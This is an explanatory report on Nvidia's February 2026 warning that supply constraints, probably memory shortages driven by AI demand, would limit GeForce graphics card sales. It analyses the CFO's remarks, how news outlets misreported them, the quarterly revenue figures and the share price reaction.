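# Nvidia's February 2026 warning about GeForce graphics card supply

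## GeForce cards, their memory and Nvidia's fiscal calendar

Nvidia, a chip designer based in Santa Clara, California, sells graphics processors for gaming PCs under the GeForce brand. On 25 February 2026 Nvidia (2026) reported a record year for its gaming business, with revenue up 41% to $16.0 billion. The same day, it warned investors that a supply shortage would hold the business back in the quarter then under way and beyond. The pairing drew notice because gamers wanted more cards than Nvidia expected to have.

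Gaming was once Nvidia's core business and is now a small part of it. In fiscal 2024 it brought in $10.4 billion of the company's $60.9 billion in revenue, or 17%. By fiscal 2026 gaming revenue had grown by more than half, but its share had dropped to 7% because sales to data centers had reached $193.7 billion, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026). Data centers mostly buy AI processors, which also need memory. Demand for those processors is the main reason memory ran short.

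### The parts of a card and their makers

A graphics card is a circuit board that plugs into a desktop PC and produces the picture on the screen. Its main chip is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Memory chips are soldered to the board around the GPU, and the rest is mostly power circuitry, a large cooler and sockets for monitors. Gaming laptops have the same kinds of chips on their main boards.

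A game must calculate the colors of several million pixels dozens of times a second, and each pixel's calculation hardly depends on the others. So a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units working at once, while an ordinary processor has a few fast ones. GB202, the biggest GPU in the current GeForce generation, has 24,576 of these units in its full form, according to Nvidia's technical paper on the design. Neural networks also require huge numbers of simple calculations that can run side by side, which is why chips designed for games came to be used for AI.

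The current generation is the GeForce RTX 50 family, on sale since January 2025. Nvidia calls its chip design Blackwell and uses the same name for its data center processors of that generation, so "Blackwell demand" in a company statement can refer to either. The first four cards use three GPUs: the RTX 5090 has GB202, the RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 Ti share the smaller GB203, and the RTX 5070 has GB205. Nvidia (2025) also announced a cheaper RTX 5060, with the new desktop cards starting at $299. That is the list price, which Nvidia suggests at launch, and shops often charge more.

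Nvidia designs its GPUs but owns no chip factories. It pays foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, and in its annual review it names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. TSMC makes the GPUs of the RTX 50 family on a process called 4N, a variant of its 5-nanometer technology that it developed with Nvidia. The hardware site TechPowerUp notes in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* that the previous generation of GeForce cards used the same process. TSMC therefore already knew the process well when it began making the RTX 50 GPUs.

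Nvidia names SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States as its memory suppliers. Together they make most of the world's memory chips of this type, so if all three cannot supply enough, Nvidia has few other sources.

Nvidia sells a limited number of finished cards under its own name, the Founders Editions. Board partners such as MSI, Asus and Gigabyte make most of the others. They buy GPUs from Nvidia, design a board and cooler for them, and sell the cards under their own brands. TechPowerUp's *MSI GeForce RTX 5090 Suprim SOC Review* covers one such card, which has the same GB202 chip as Nvidia's own RTX 5090. PC makers also buy GPUs for laptops and ready-built desktops.

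A shortage of any one part can limit the supply of a graphics card. Nvidia says in its annual review that a lack of components from other companies has delayed sales of some products in the past, and that waits for certain supplies have sometimes exceeded twelve months. A card on sale in spring 2026 may well contain parts that Nvidia ordered in early 2025.

### DRAM, GDDR7 and HBM

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of nearly every computer. It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh its contents many times a second, and it loses them when the power goes off.

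A GPU has a small amount of faster memory on the chip itself. On the RTX 5090, this includes 96 MB of shared cache. Nvidia's product page *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 32 GB of DRAM on the card, more than 300 times as much. Games keep their textures and 3D models in this DRAM, and people who run AI models on their own PCs keep the models there too.

Manufacturers sell several kinds of DRAM, which have much the same storage cells and differ mainly in how they connect to the processor. PCs and most servers use DDR, the ordinary kind, while phones and thin laptops use LPDDR, a low-power version. The other two kinds matter more to this report.

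**GDDR7** is the newest generation of graphics memory. Ordinary GDDR6, the generation before it, sends one bit at a time down each wire, as either a high or a low voltage. GDDR7 uses three voltage levels, a method called PAM3. Two three-level signals have nine possible combinations, and three bits need only eight, so two signals can carry three bits, or one and a half bits each. GDDR7 also sends signals faster, and according to TechPowerUp, the two changes together make it twice as fast as GDDR6. The RTX 50 cards were the first to use GDDR7.

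The GB202 chip has sixteen memory controllers, each 32 bits wide. In the RTX 5090, each controller handles 2 GB of the card's 32 GB. A board partner cannot sell the card with any of that memory missing, so a shortage of memory chips limits the number of finished cards even when there are GPUs to spare.

**HBM**, or high-bandwidth memory, is DRAM made by stacking several thin memory chips and running vertical connections through them. The stack sits beside the GPU in the same package, instead of a few centimeters away on the board. The short distance allows far more wires. Each stack in the version that Blackwell data center processors use has 1,024 data lines, compared with 32 for a GDDR7 chip. HBM moves much more data per unit of energy, but it is harder to make and costs much more, which is why it is used in AI processors and not in gaming cards.

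| Nvidia product | Use | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GeForce RTX 50 | Gaming desktops and laptops | GDDR7 (the desktop RTX 5050 launched with GDDR6) |
| RTX PRO Blackwell | Workstations and some servers | GDDR7 |
| DGX Spark | Small desktop computer for AI work | LPDDR |
| Blackwell data center systems such as GB200 | Training and running large AI models | HBM for the GPUs, LPDDR for the main processors |

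GeForce cards and data center GPUs use different memory chips, but the same three companies make both and have to divide their factory capacity between them. GeForce cards overlap more closely with workstation cards. Nvidia's technical paper on the RTX PRO cards covers the same GB202 chip and GDDR7 memory as its GeForce paper. In its results of 25 February, Nvidia mentioned a new 72 GB version of the RTX PRO 5000 workstation card, which has more than twice the memory of an RTX 5090.

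### The fiscal calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 therefore fell mostly in calendar 2025, and fiscal 2027 falls mostly in calendar 2026. A quarter normally lasts thirteen weeks.

| Quarter | First day | Last day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 | 27 October 2025 | 25 January 2026 |
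| First quarter of fiscal 2027 | 26 January 2026 | 26 April 2026 |
| Second quarter of fiscal 2027 | 27 April 2026 | 26 July 2026 |
| Third quarter of fiscal 2027 | 27 July 2026 | 25 October 2026 |
| Fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 | 26 October 2026 | 31 January 2027 |

Nvidia publishes results about a month after a quarter closes. It reported its first quarter of fiscal 2027 on 20 May (Nvidia, 2026) and its second on 26 August. Because of this delay, the first quarter was already a third over when Nvidia gave its warning on 25 February, so the company was partly describing shipments it could see and partly forecasting.

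The fourth quarter includes Black Friday and Christmas, and Nvidia notes that its desktop gaming products usually sell better in the second half of its fiscal year. A fall in sales from the fourth quarter to the first would therefore not be unusual in itself. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier avoids this seasonal effect. However, fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, so its fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, which adds nearly 8% to that quarter's revenue if weekly sales stay level.

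### When Nvidia counts a sale

Nvidia books revenue when control of a product passes to its customer, which for GeForce is usually a board partner, a distributor or a PC maker. When a gamer buys the card from a shop weeks or months later, that payment does not appear in Nvidia's accounts.

Between the two events the card belongs to the channel, the trade's word for everyone between Nvidia and the final buyer. Channel inventory is the stock of chips and cards that Nvidia has already sold but that board partners, distributors and shops still hold. It is separate from the $21.4 billion of inventory on Nvidia's own balance sheet, which covers goods and materials that the company has yet to sell. With everything valued at Nvidia's prices, the relation is simple:

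Nvidia's sales into the channel = sales from the channel to final buyers + the change in channel inventory

Nvidia's gaming revenue can fall even when gamers buy as many cards as before. If gamers buy 100 units every quarter and partners add 10 to their inventory before the holidays, Nvidia books sales of 110 units. If partners run down those 10 units the next quarter, it books 90, and its revenue drops by 18%. Nvidia gave this kind of explanation for the 13% drop in its gaming revenue from the third to the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026, writing that channel inventory had "naturally moderated" after strong holiday demand.

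In a shortage, shops can keep selling from stock for a while after Nvidia's deliveries slow, so the company's revenue may weaken before shelves look empty. When a shop marks up a scarce card, the shop keeps the extra money, and Nvidia's revenue rises only if Nvidia charges its own customers more. Nvidia also subtracts rebates and marketing payments to partners before it reports revenue.

Besides graphics cards, Nvidia's gaming line includes GPUs for gaming laptops, the GeForce NOW game-streaming service, and chips for game consoles, such as the processor in Nintendo's Switch 2. Gaming revenue is therefore a poor guide to the number of cards in shops, though it is a fair guide to the size of the business.

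### What the company issues on results day

Nvidia releases its quarterly results in a fixed order, which it announced four weeks ahead (Nvidia, 2026). A press release comes first, at about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time, with the headline figures, the forecast for the next quarter and highlights for each line of business. A written commentary by the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, follows immediately. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* (2026) is a few pages long and briefly explains the changes in each figure.

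The conference call starts at 2 p.m., which leaves listeners about forty minutes to read. Kress and the chief executive, Jensen Huang, speak first and then take questions. Anyone can listen, but only financial analysts and institutional investors may ask questions, so the gaming press cannot follow up about graphics cards. The transcript, FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), lists twelve outside participants, all analysts at banks and research firms.

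Nvidia also sends the press release and the commentary to the US securities regulator. In its *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2026), Nvidia says it is furnishing the two documents, not filing them, which spares it one form of liability for misleading statements. The annual report on Form 10-K, which Nvidia signed the same day, is filed. The gaming highlights in the press release mentioned the record year but not the supply warning. Nvidia put the warning in the commentary, Kress's opening remarks on the call and the 10-K's risk factors.

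## What Nvidia said about gaming supply on 25 February 2026

Nvidia's warning consists of one written sentence, a spoken version of the same sentence and a short answer to an analyst. None of them contains a number or the name of a particular card. News sites guessed at the missing details, and some attributed their guesses to Nvidia.

### The press release and the written commentary

In the gaming section of its press release, which left out the supply warning, Nvidia (2026) gave revenue figures and described new features, such as an updated version of DLSS, its software for improving game graphics with AI. The company forecast total revenue of $78.0 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%, but did not divide the total among its businesses. That 2% is about $1.6 billion, more than 40% of gaming revenue in the quarter just reported. Gaming sales could therefore fall substantially without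 pushing Nvidia's total revenue outside the forecast range.

The warning first appeared in Kress's written commentary, as the last of three sentences on gaming. Nvidia described "supply constraints" as "a headwind to Gaming in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and beyond". The commentary has similar paragraphs on data centers, workstation cards and cars, but only the gaming paragraph includes a forecast.

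"Headwind" is investors' jargon for anything that holds a business back. A business facing one can still grow, only more slowly, so the word does not necessarily mean that revenue will fall. "And beyond" gives no end date and could mean another three months or three years.

In February 2026 Nvidia gave no date for supply to stabilize, though Kress had done so during an earlier shortage. In late 2024, AleksandarK reported in *NVIDIA Warns*, she said that limited supply might reduce gaming revenue in the following quarter but should stabilize in early 2025. Nvidia was then cutting production of its old RTX 40 cards shortly before the RTX 50 launch, so it presumably had a good idea of when supply would recover.

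### Kress's opening remarks

On the call that afternoon, Kress repeated the warning almost word for word. According to the transcript, Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), she first reassured investors that end demand, meaning demand from final buyers, "remains strong" and that channel inventory levels "are healthy". Her warning was that Nvidia would have too few products to meet that demand.

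She gave no figures for demand or inventory. Her account needs outside evidence because any company would rather blame a weak quarter on supply than on demand, since customers who cannot find a card may still buy one later. Card prices should have risen in the following months if demand was strong and supply was short, while shops should have been discounting if demand was weak. Either change might have taken some weeks to appear because distributors and retailers still had stock to sell.

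Kress also said gaming revenue had grown over the past year because of strong demand for Blackwell "and improved supply". Nvidia had credited only demand in its written commentary. By her account, GeForce supply had been improving, but the company now expected it to worsen.

### Stacy Rasgon's question

Four analysts asked about other subjects before anyone brought up gaming. The fifth, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research, began with data center growth. He then said he understood "the memory issues and everything else" and asked whether gaming could still grow in fiscal 2027 or whether memory would put it under more pressure.

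Nobody from Nvidia had mentioned a memory shortage on the call, but Rasgon could assume his listeners knew about it. Nearly three weeks earlier, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness* (2026) had described a report by the news site The Information that linked the shortage to Nvidia's plans for GeForce.

Kress answered the data center part first. On gaming, she said Nvidia would love to have more supply, but that "for a couple quarters, it is going to be very tight". If things improved "by the end of the year", she said, there would be "an opportunity to think about" growth over the previous year. She added that it was too early to know and that Nvidia would get back to Rasgon as soon as it could. None of the seven analysts who spoke after him returned to gaming.

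Both of her time limits are vague. "A couple quarters" most naturally means the first two quarters of fiscal 2027, which ended on 26 July, but counted from the day of the call it would run to late August. "The end of the year" could mean December 2026 or the end of the fiscal year on 31 January 2027. January is slightly more likely because Rasgon had asked about the fiscal year, but the two dates are only a month apart.

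Gaming revenue had to exceed the previous year's $16.0 billion to grow in fiscal 2027. An improvement in the last weeks of the year would have come too late to add much to the annual total, so Kress probably had in mind a second-half recovery strong enough to make up for a poor first half. She predicted neither such a recovery nor a fall in annual revenue.

Tom's Hardware suggested in *Nvidia posts record $215 billion annual revenue in latest quarterly earnings report* that GeForce sales might be down year over year in both the first and second quarters. That is a sensible reading of "very tight", but it is the site's own inference.

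### Whether Kress blamed memory

Kress did not say which part was short. When she discussed gaming, she spoke only of "supply", and she mentioned memory once on the call, as a selling point of a new workstation card. Only Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, raised memory as a problem. He asked Huang whether Nvidia could find ways to use less of it to protect its profit margins. Huang replied that margins depend on making each generation of products much better than the last, and did not address memory.

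The two main candidates for the scarce part are the GPU and the GDDR7 memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns of constrained supply of gaming GPUs* noted that Nvidia had not said which it was. Nvidia might have been moving its reserved production capacity at TSMC from gaming GPUs to AI processors, or memory makers might have been producing more HBM and less GDDR7.

The difference matters for judging Nvidia's part in the shortage. Nvidia decides how to divide its capacity at TSMC. It has less control over how Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron use their factories, although they make so much HBM in large part because of its orders for AI processors.

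Memory is the more likely of the two. Rasgon assumed it in his question, and Kress answered without correcting him, but that is much weaker evidence than a statement from the finance chief herself. GamesBeat's *Nvidia’s comments on supplies for gaming chips* handled this well by quoting Kress on supply and writing that high demand for AI chips was "presumably" the cause.

Several other outlets attributed the explanation to Kress herself:

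- FRVR's *Nvidia admits gaming GPU shortages will continue amongst “very tight” memory constraints* (2026) had her explaining that the supply of memory for Nvidia's GPU division would be very tight.
- Insider Gaming's *NVIDIA Warns of Tight Memory Supply for Coming Quarters* made the same substitution in its headline.
- Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s QoQ Gaming Revenue Takes a Hit as the Company Warns Gamers* reported that she had disclosed a problem in securing enough memory.
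- Tom's Guide's *Nvidia exec warns GPU supply could be ‘very tight’ over following months* had her blaming the RAM shortage. It also set the words "more aggressive" in quotation marks beside her warning, a phrase that nobody used on the call.

These outlets may well have been right about the cause, but their readers would think that Nvidia had confirmed it on 25 February.

Some coverage also used the shortage to explain Nvidia's fourth-quarter results. IGN's *Nvidia Admits Graphics Card Shortage Isn't Ending Any Time Soon* (2026) reported that gaming revenue had fallen 13% from the previous quarter, likely because of shrinking memory stocks. Nvidia attributed the fall to channel inventory and mentioned supply constraints only in its outlook.

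### Remarks about the whole company

Kress's other remarks about supply during the call are easy to mistake for comments on graphics cards, so the table separates them.

| What Kress said | What it concerned | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply constraints would be a headwind | Gaming | First quarter of fiscal 2027 "and beyond" |
| Supply would be "very tight" | Gaming | "A couple quarters" |
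| Growth was possible if things improved | Gaming revenue in fiscal 2027 | "By the end of the year" |
| Nvidia had inventory and supply commitments to address future demand | Mainly data centers, from the context | Shipments into calendar 2027 |
| Nvidia had secured inventory and capacity | The whole company | "Beyond the next several quarters" |
| Tight supply would persist for "our advanced architectures" | The whole company, from the context | None given |

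She made the last two remarks after turning from the separate businesses to the company's overall finances. She said purchase commitments had risen significantly and extended further into the future than usual, because Nvidia could see demand further ahead.

Kress did not define "advanced architectures". The phrase could include GeForce RTX 50 cards, which use the Blackwell design. However, Nvidia generally talks about architectures in connection with its AI systems, and in the same sentence Kress expressed confidence about the "growth opportunity ahead". Her remark was therefore probably not a second warning about gaming.

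PC Gamer's *We expect supply constraints to be the headwind to gaming in Q1* distinguished the warning about gaming from the later remarks about secured supply. Its writer took the later remarks to cover Nvidia's entire range of hardware and guessed that a large part of the secured supply would go to AI products. If so, that would explain how Nvidia could tell investors both that it had arranged supply well in advance and that it expected to run short of gaming products. Kress did not say how the company would divide what it had bought.

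### From "a couple quarters" to the end of the year

The most widely repeated version of the warning came from the news agency Reuters. Deborah Sophia wrote in *Nvidia expects gaming chips shortage to last until year-end* that a global shortage of gaming chips "could last" until the end of 2026, according to an Nvidia executive. She quoted Kress's answer nearly in full, and the quotation shows that Kress had mentioned the end of the year as a time by which things might have improved, not as when the shortage would end.

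It is fair to say the shortage "could last" until year-end, because Kress left open the chance that supply would not improve by then. The headline's claim that Nvidia "expects" this is too strong, because her expectation covered only a couple of quarters. She was also talking about Nvidia's own supply, not a global shortage of gaming chips, which would also involve the makers of other graphics cards and consoles.

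Two days later, Outlook Respawn's *NVIDIA Says Gaming Chip Shortage May Last Through 2026* (2026) used "may" in its headline but stated without qualification in its opening that Nvidia expected the shortage to persist until the end of 2026. The hardware site Overclocking.com reported in *NVIDIA announces supply constraints for 2026* that the constraints would start in the first quarter of 2026 and continue throughout the year. It also seems to have confused fiscal and calendar years, since it compared sales in the fourth quarter of 2025 with "the same period in 2025".

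### The idea of a shortage lasting years

The longest specific period Kress mentioned in connection with gaming on 25 February was the rest of the year. She said nothing about gaming constraints lasting for years. The phrase "and beyond" allows for a longer shortage but is not a prediction of one.

The idea probably came from coverage that placed her open-ended phrase next to other people's forecasts. IGN called "and beyond" the concerning part of the warning. It then cited Anshel Sag, an analyst at the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, who had earlier told the site that he expected the memory shortage to extend into 2027 or 2028. IGN concluded that Kress's words made his forecast seem more likely. IGN clearly attributed the later dates to Sag, but a reader could easily mistake them for Nvidia's.

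An FRVR headline combined Kress's warning with separate reports that Nvidia would not launch new gaming GPUs until 2028. Neowin's *Nvidia might have just confirmed previous RTX 6000 release date rumors* treated the warning as possible support for such reports. Kress had not discussed the next generation of GeForce cards. A parts shortage might lead Nvidia to delay a launch, but a 2028 launch would not mean that current cards stayed scarce until then.

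Kress later gave a horizon of more than a year, which may have added to the confusion. After Nvidia's August results, Manufacturing Dive reported that she expected supply to trail demand at least through the fiscal year ending in early 2028. That forecast came six months after the February call and concerned Nvidia's supply as a whole, not just gaming.

### The speaker and the date

Both Tom's Hardware articles attributed the answer about "a couple of quarters" to Huang, and one reported in its opening that the chief executive had warned of tight supply. The transcript marks Kress as the speaker, and Reuters, GamesBeat and PC Gamer all credited her with the remarks they quoted. Huang did not discuss gaming supply on the call. The wording is nearly the same in all these versions, though reporters tidied Kress's phrase "additional more supply" in different ways.

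The mistake does not change the forecast, but it could mislead someone looking for Huang's view of the gaming business. He spent his time talking about AI infrastructure, and only one of the twelve analysts asked about gaming.

Nvidia released its results and held the call on Wednesday 25 February. The call began at 2 p.m. in California, which was 3:30 a.m. on Thursday in Bengaluru, where Sophia reported the story for Reuters. Her article is therefore datelined 26 February, though its text correctly places the call on Wednesday. IGN's article also appeared on the 26th. Writers who use the date of such articles as the date of the results will be a day off.

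### What the forecast commits Nvidia to

Under US securities law, the warning is a forward-looking statement, meaning one about plans or expectations rather than existing facts. Congress gave such statements special protection in 1995, in the two sections of law that Nvidia cites at the end of its commentary. Investors generally cannot win a private lawsuit over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company labeled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. Even if those warnings are inadequate, investors must prove that the people responsible knew the forecast was false.

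In its commentary, Nvidia lists its expectations about supply and demand among its forward-looking statements. It then names factors that could make them wrong, including its reliance on other companies to manufacture, assemble, package and test its products. It does not mention memory among these factors. Nvidia also says that the forecasts do not guarantee future performance, that they apply only on the day it made them, and that it has no obligation to update them unless the law requires it.

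A company can give a brief caution with a spoken forecast and refer listeners to a written document for the details. Toshiya Hari, who runs investor relations at Nvidia, did this at the start of the call, before Kress discussed gaming.

The protection does not cover statements about the present. Kress was describing conditions in February when she said that demand remained strong and channel inventory was healthy. Investors could in principle challenge those claims if Nvidia had known otherwise, but "strong" and "healthy" are so vague that they would be difficult to prove false.

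Nvidia therefore did not commit to supplying a specific number of cards, holding prices or ending the shortage by a certain date. The warning mainly served to lower investors' expectations. It also gave the company some protection, because shareholders might later have complained that Nvidia had misled them if it had celebrated a record year in gaming without mentioning a shortage it could already see.

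The closest Nvidia came to a promise was when Kress told Rasgon that the company would get back to him, though it had no legal duty to do so. Before the call ended, Hari announced that Nvidia would discuss its first-quarter results on 20 May, which would give investors another chance to ask.

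## What the $3.7 billion gaming figure shows

In the latest quarter Nvidia had reported when it gave its warning, gaming revenue was up by almost half from a year earlier but down by an eighth from the previous quarter. The table shows both changes and the full-year change, calculated from the figures in Nvidia's commentary. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Comparison | Earlier | Latest | Difference | Change |
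| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 with the quarter before | 4,265 | 3,727 | −538 | −12.6% |
| Fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 with the same quarter a year before | 2,544 | 3,727 | +1,183 | +46.5% |
| Fiscal 2026 with fiscal 2025 | 11,350 | 16,042 | +4,692 | +41.3% |

Each percentage is the difference divided by the earlier figure. Nvidia rounds the percentages to 13%, 47% and 41%. The annual gaming total was well above the previous record of $12,462 million, set in fiscal 2022.

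Oddly, the holiday quarter contributed least to that record. The third and fourth quarters together brought in $7,992 million, which leaves $8,050 million for the first two. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Gaming revenue hits a record $3.8 billion* covered the first quarter, so the second must have brought in close to $4.3 billion. Gaming revenue therefore stayed near $4.3 billion in the second and third quarters, then fell slightly below its first-quarter level in the fourth.

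### The weak quarter a year earlier

The 47% growth rate is high partly because the year-earlier quarter was weak. That quarter ended on 26 January 2025, while Nvidia was replacing its RTX 40 cards with the RTX 50 family, and its results listed the new cards only as an announcement. Gaming revenue fell 22% from the previous quarter and 11% from a year earlier. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results* attributed the drop to "limited supply for both Blackwell and Ada GPUs". Ada is the chip design used in the RTX 40 cards.

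Weaker demand may also have played a part. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Smashes Earnings On Red Hot AI Demand For Double Year-On-Year Gains* noted that sales often slow when a new generation is about to appear, and the RTX 50 cards reached shops only at the end of January. But on the February 2025 call, Kress said that demand had stayed strong through the holidays and that supply constraints had affected shipments, PC Gamer reported. In the following quarter, with the new cards on sale, gaming revenue rose 48%.

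There are two simple ways to correct for the weak base:

- If revenue in the year-earlier quarter had merely held at the previous quarter's $3,279 million, growth to $3,727 million would have been 14%.
- Nvidia's gaming revenue two years earlier, in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, was $2,865 million. Growth since then was 30%, which also works out at about 14% a year.

So the business was growing, but probably much more slowly than 47%. The annual growth figure is less distorted because the weak quarter was only one of four. Replacing that quarter's revenue with $3,279 million would reduce the year's growth from 41% to 33%. Even 33% may be too high, because some gamers who could not find a card in late 2024, or chose to wait, presumably bought one in fiscal 2026 instead, which lowered one year's revenue and raised the next.

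### The holiday quarter in earlier years

Nvidia's figures for the four previous years do not support Tom's Hardware's description of the 13% drop from the third quarter to the fourth as "in line with seasonal trends". The figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* and the matching documents for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025. Revenue is again in millions of dollars.

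| Fiscal year | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Change | Influences Nvidia mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 3,221 | 3,420 | +6% | More GeForce sales, fewer console chips |
| 2023 | 1,574 | 1,831 | +16% | Arrival of RTX 40 cards, fewer console chips |
| 2024 | 2,856 | 2,865 | 0% | Launch of the RTX 40 SUPER cards |
| 2025 | 3,279 | 2,544 | −22% | Limited supply of old and new GPUs |
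| 2026 | 4,265 | 3,727 | −13% | Channel inventory after the holidays |

Gaming revenue fell in only one of the four holiday quarters before fiscal 2026, and Nvidia blamed that fall on supply. A double-digit fall was therefore unusual, which gives some support to the suspicion that supply was already a problem in late 2025.

I would not put much weight on four data points, though, and none of them was an ordinary year.

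In fiscal 2022, people were also buying graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency, and Nvidia acknowledged that it had limited knowledge of how much this added to demand. The third quarter of fiscal 2023 was a very low starting point because Nvidia had cut shipments that year so partners could sell excess stock. When Nvidia (2023) reported that year's results, Huang described gaming as recovering from a post-pandemic downturn. New cards helped gaming revenue in the fourth quarters of fiscal 2023 and 2024. Nvidia's gaming highlights for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 include better graphics software and a monitor technology, but no new graphics card. Without a launch, partners had less reason to stock up.

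Game consoles also complicate the comparison. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, Nvidia sold fewer console chips in the fourth quarter than in the third, probably because console makers order ahead of the holidays. A similar dip in chips for Nintendo's Switch 2, unrelated to graphics cards, could explain part of the $538 million fall in fiscal 2026. Outsiders cannot check this because Nvidia does not publish its console revenue.

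### Channel inventory or a memory shortage

Nvidia attributed the drop to channel inventory, the stock held by partners and shops, which it said had "naturally moderated". If gamers spent the same amount in both quarters, changes in that stock must account for the whole $538 million. For example, partners and shops could have added $269 million of stock before the holidays and then run it down by the same amount. If gamers spent more over the holidays, the swing in stock must have been larger.

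The arithmetic is equally consistent with a memory shortage, because partners' inventory also falls when they cannot get enough GPUs or memory. The question is whether partners wanted to order more than Nvidia could deliver, and Nvidia's only comment on this was the word "naturally". Figures for orders, channel stocks and sales to gamers could settle it, but Nvidia released none of them for GeForce.

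Wccftech doubted Nvidia's account and attributed the fall to the memory shortage. It noted that retail prices had risen over the previous few weeks and that mainstream cards were in limited supply, but it gave no shipment figures. Much of that price increase probably came too late to affect fourth-quarter revenue, because the quarter had ended on 25 January, a month before the results.

Nvidia's record also supports its account. A year earlier, it openly blamed limited supply for a larger fall in gaming revenue, so it was evidently willing to admit such problems. It was also describing a finished quarter this time, so the legal protection for forecasts did not apply.

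Workstation revenue rose by $561 million in the same quarter, slightly more than gaming revenue fell, and many workstation cards use the same GDDR7 memory as gaming cards. In figures that Nvidia later regrouped, revenue outside data centers was almost flat, rising from $5,791 million to $5,813 million. Nvidia may have moved scarce parts from gaming to workstation cards, or the two changes may have been unrelated.

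Inventory probably explains most of the fall, though memory supply may have begun to limit some shipments before the quarter ended. The 13% drop is therefore weak evidence of a shortage. Revenue and prices after January are a better test of the warning.

### Gaming's share of Nvidia's sales

Gaming made up 5.5% of Nvidia's revenue in the fourth quarter, or $3.7 billion out of $68.1 billion. Its share for the whole year was 7.4%. Data centers brought in $62.3 billion in the quarter, which was 91.5% of the total and about 17 times as much as gaming.

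Four years earlier, in fiscal 2022, gaming was Nvidia's largest business. It brought in $12.5 billion, or 46% of revenue, compared with $10.6 billion from data centers. Gaming revenue has since grown by 29%, while data center revenue has become eighteen times as large.

Data center revenue rose by $11.1 billion between the third and fourth quarters of fiscal 2026, while gaming revenue fell by about one-twentieth of that amount.

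A higher figure for gaming's share comes from the headline of the Tom's Hardware article on Nvidia's record revenue, which put gaming GPUs at 11.45% of the total. The article itself applies the percentage to all graphics products, which it says earned $22.201 billion in fiscal 2026. It lists three kinds of revenue:

- $16.042 billion from gaming
- $3.191 billion from professional visualization, meaning workstation products
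- $0.619 billion from the category that Nvidia calls "OEM and Other"

These add up to only $19.852 billion. The missing $2.349 billion equals Nvidia's automotive revenue, so the total seems to include car products by mistake.

The percentage is also wrong. The $22.201 billion is 10.3% of Nvidia's total revenue of $215.938 billion. The article appears to have divided it by data center revenue of $193.737 billion instead, which gives 11.459%, or 11.45% if truncated instead of rounded. The three categories the article names made up 9.2% of Nvidia's revenue, and gaming alone made up 7.4%.

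Nvidia also reports a segment called Graphics, which had revenue of $22.459 billion, or 10.4% of the total. It is easily confused with gaming, but Graphics revenue rose 6% in the fourth quarter while gaming revenue fell 13%.

### The share price on 26 February

Nvidia's shares fell the day after the results, but the coverage gave little sign that gaming was the reason. The stock closed at a three-month high on Wednesday 25 February. It rose at first in after-hours trading, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia tops Wall Street’s expectations again as data center revenue surges 75%* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia shares fall as upbeat forecasts fail to excite investors* (2026) reported that it was down 4.8% at $186.28 by Thursday morning. The fall also helped pull down the wider market. The Nasdaq composite index was down 1.6% early that afternoon, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nvidia beats Wall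 Street but sellers drag down market* (2026).

Gerut (2026), in *What AI bubble?*, put Nvidia's value at $4.8 trillion on the day of the results. A 4.8% fall from there is about $230 billion, more than fourteen times a full year of gaming revenue. A loss that large would be hard to explain by a shortage of graphics cards.

Nvidia also forecast revenue of $78.0 billion for the next quarter, above the $72.6 billion analysts had expected. The $5.4 billion difference was larger than Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter just reported.

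Most explanations for the fall in Nvidia's stock concerned AI. On the earnings call, analysts had pressed Huang on whether the big cloud companies could keep up capital spending of nearly $700 billion a year. In *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat*, Nguyen cited Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley, who thought those companies' free cash flow was under heavy pressure but was fairly optimistic himself. She added that investors might have expected the strong results because Nvidia's customers had already announced higher spending.

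*Nvidia shares fall as investors fret over returns, look past strong results* (Singh, 2026) mentioned competing AI chips and unease that Nvidia was investing in the AI industry instead of returning more money to shareholders. Semafor's *Nvidia stock falls despite strong earnings* (2026) mentioned uncertainty over whether China would allow purchases of Nvidia's H200 AI processors.

Nguyen wrote that the rising cost of memory had become a concern for Nvidia's investors. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen thought the company had probably secured its memory supply and prices before the shortage. He welcomed its forecast of a 75% gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products.

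Rasgon was the only analyst to ask about gaming on the call, but in the later remarks Nguyen quoted, he discussed demand and future earnings and was not "sure what else investors want to hear at this point". Two weeks later, S&P Global's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026) counted gaming among the softer parts of the results and noted that data centers and workstation products had more than made up for them.

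## How AI demand reduced the memory available for graphics cards

The memory shortage that Rasgon mentioned on the February call began at Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. They make all their DRAM, including GDDR7, HBM and the DDR5 used in servers and PCs, with a limited supply of silicon wafers and factory space. AI companies ordered far more HBM and server memory in 2025 and 2026, so the manufacturers gave those products a growing share of their capacity.

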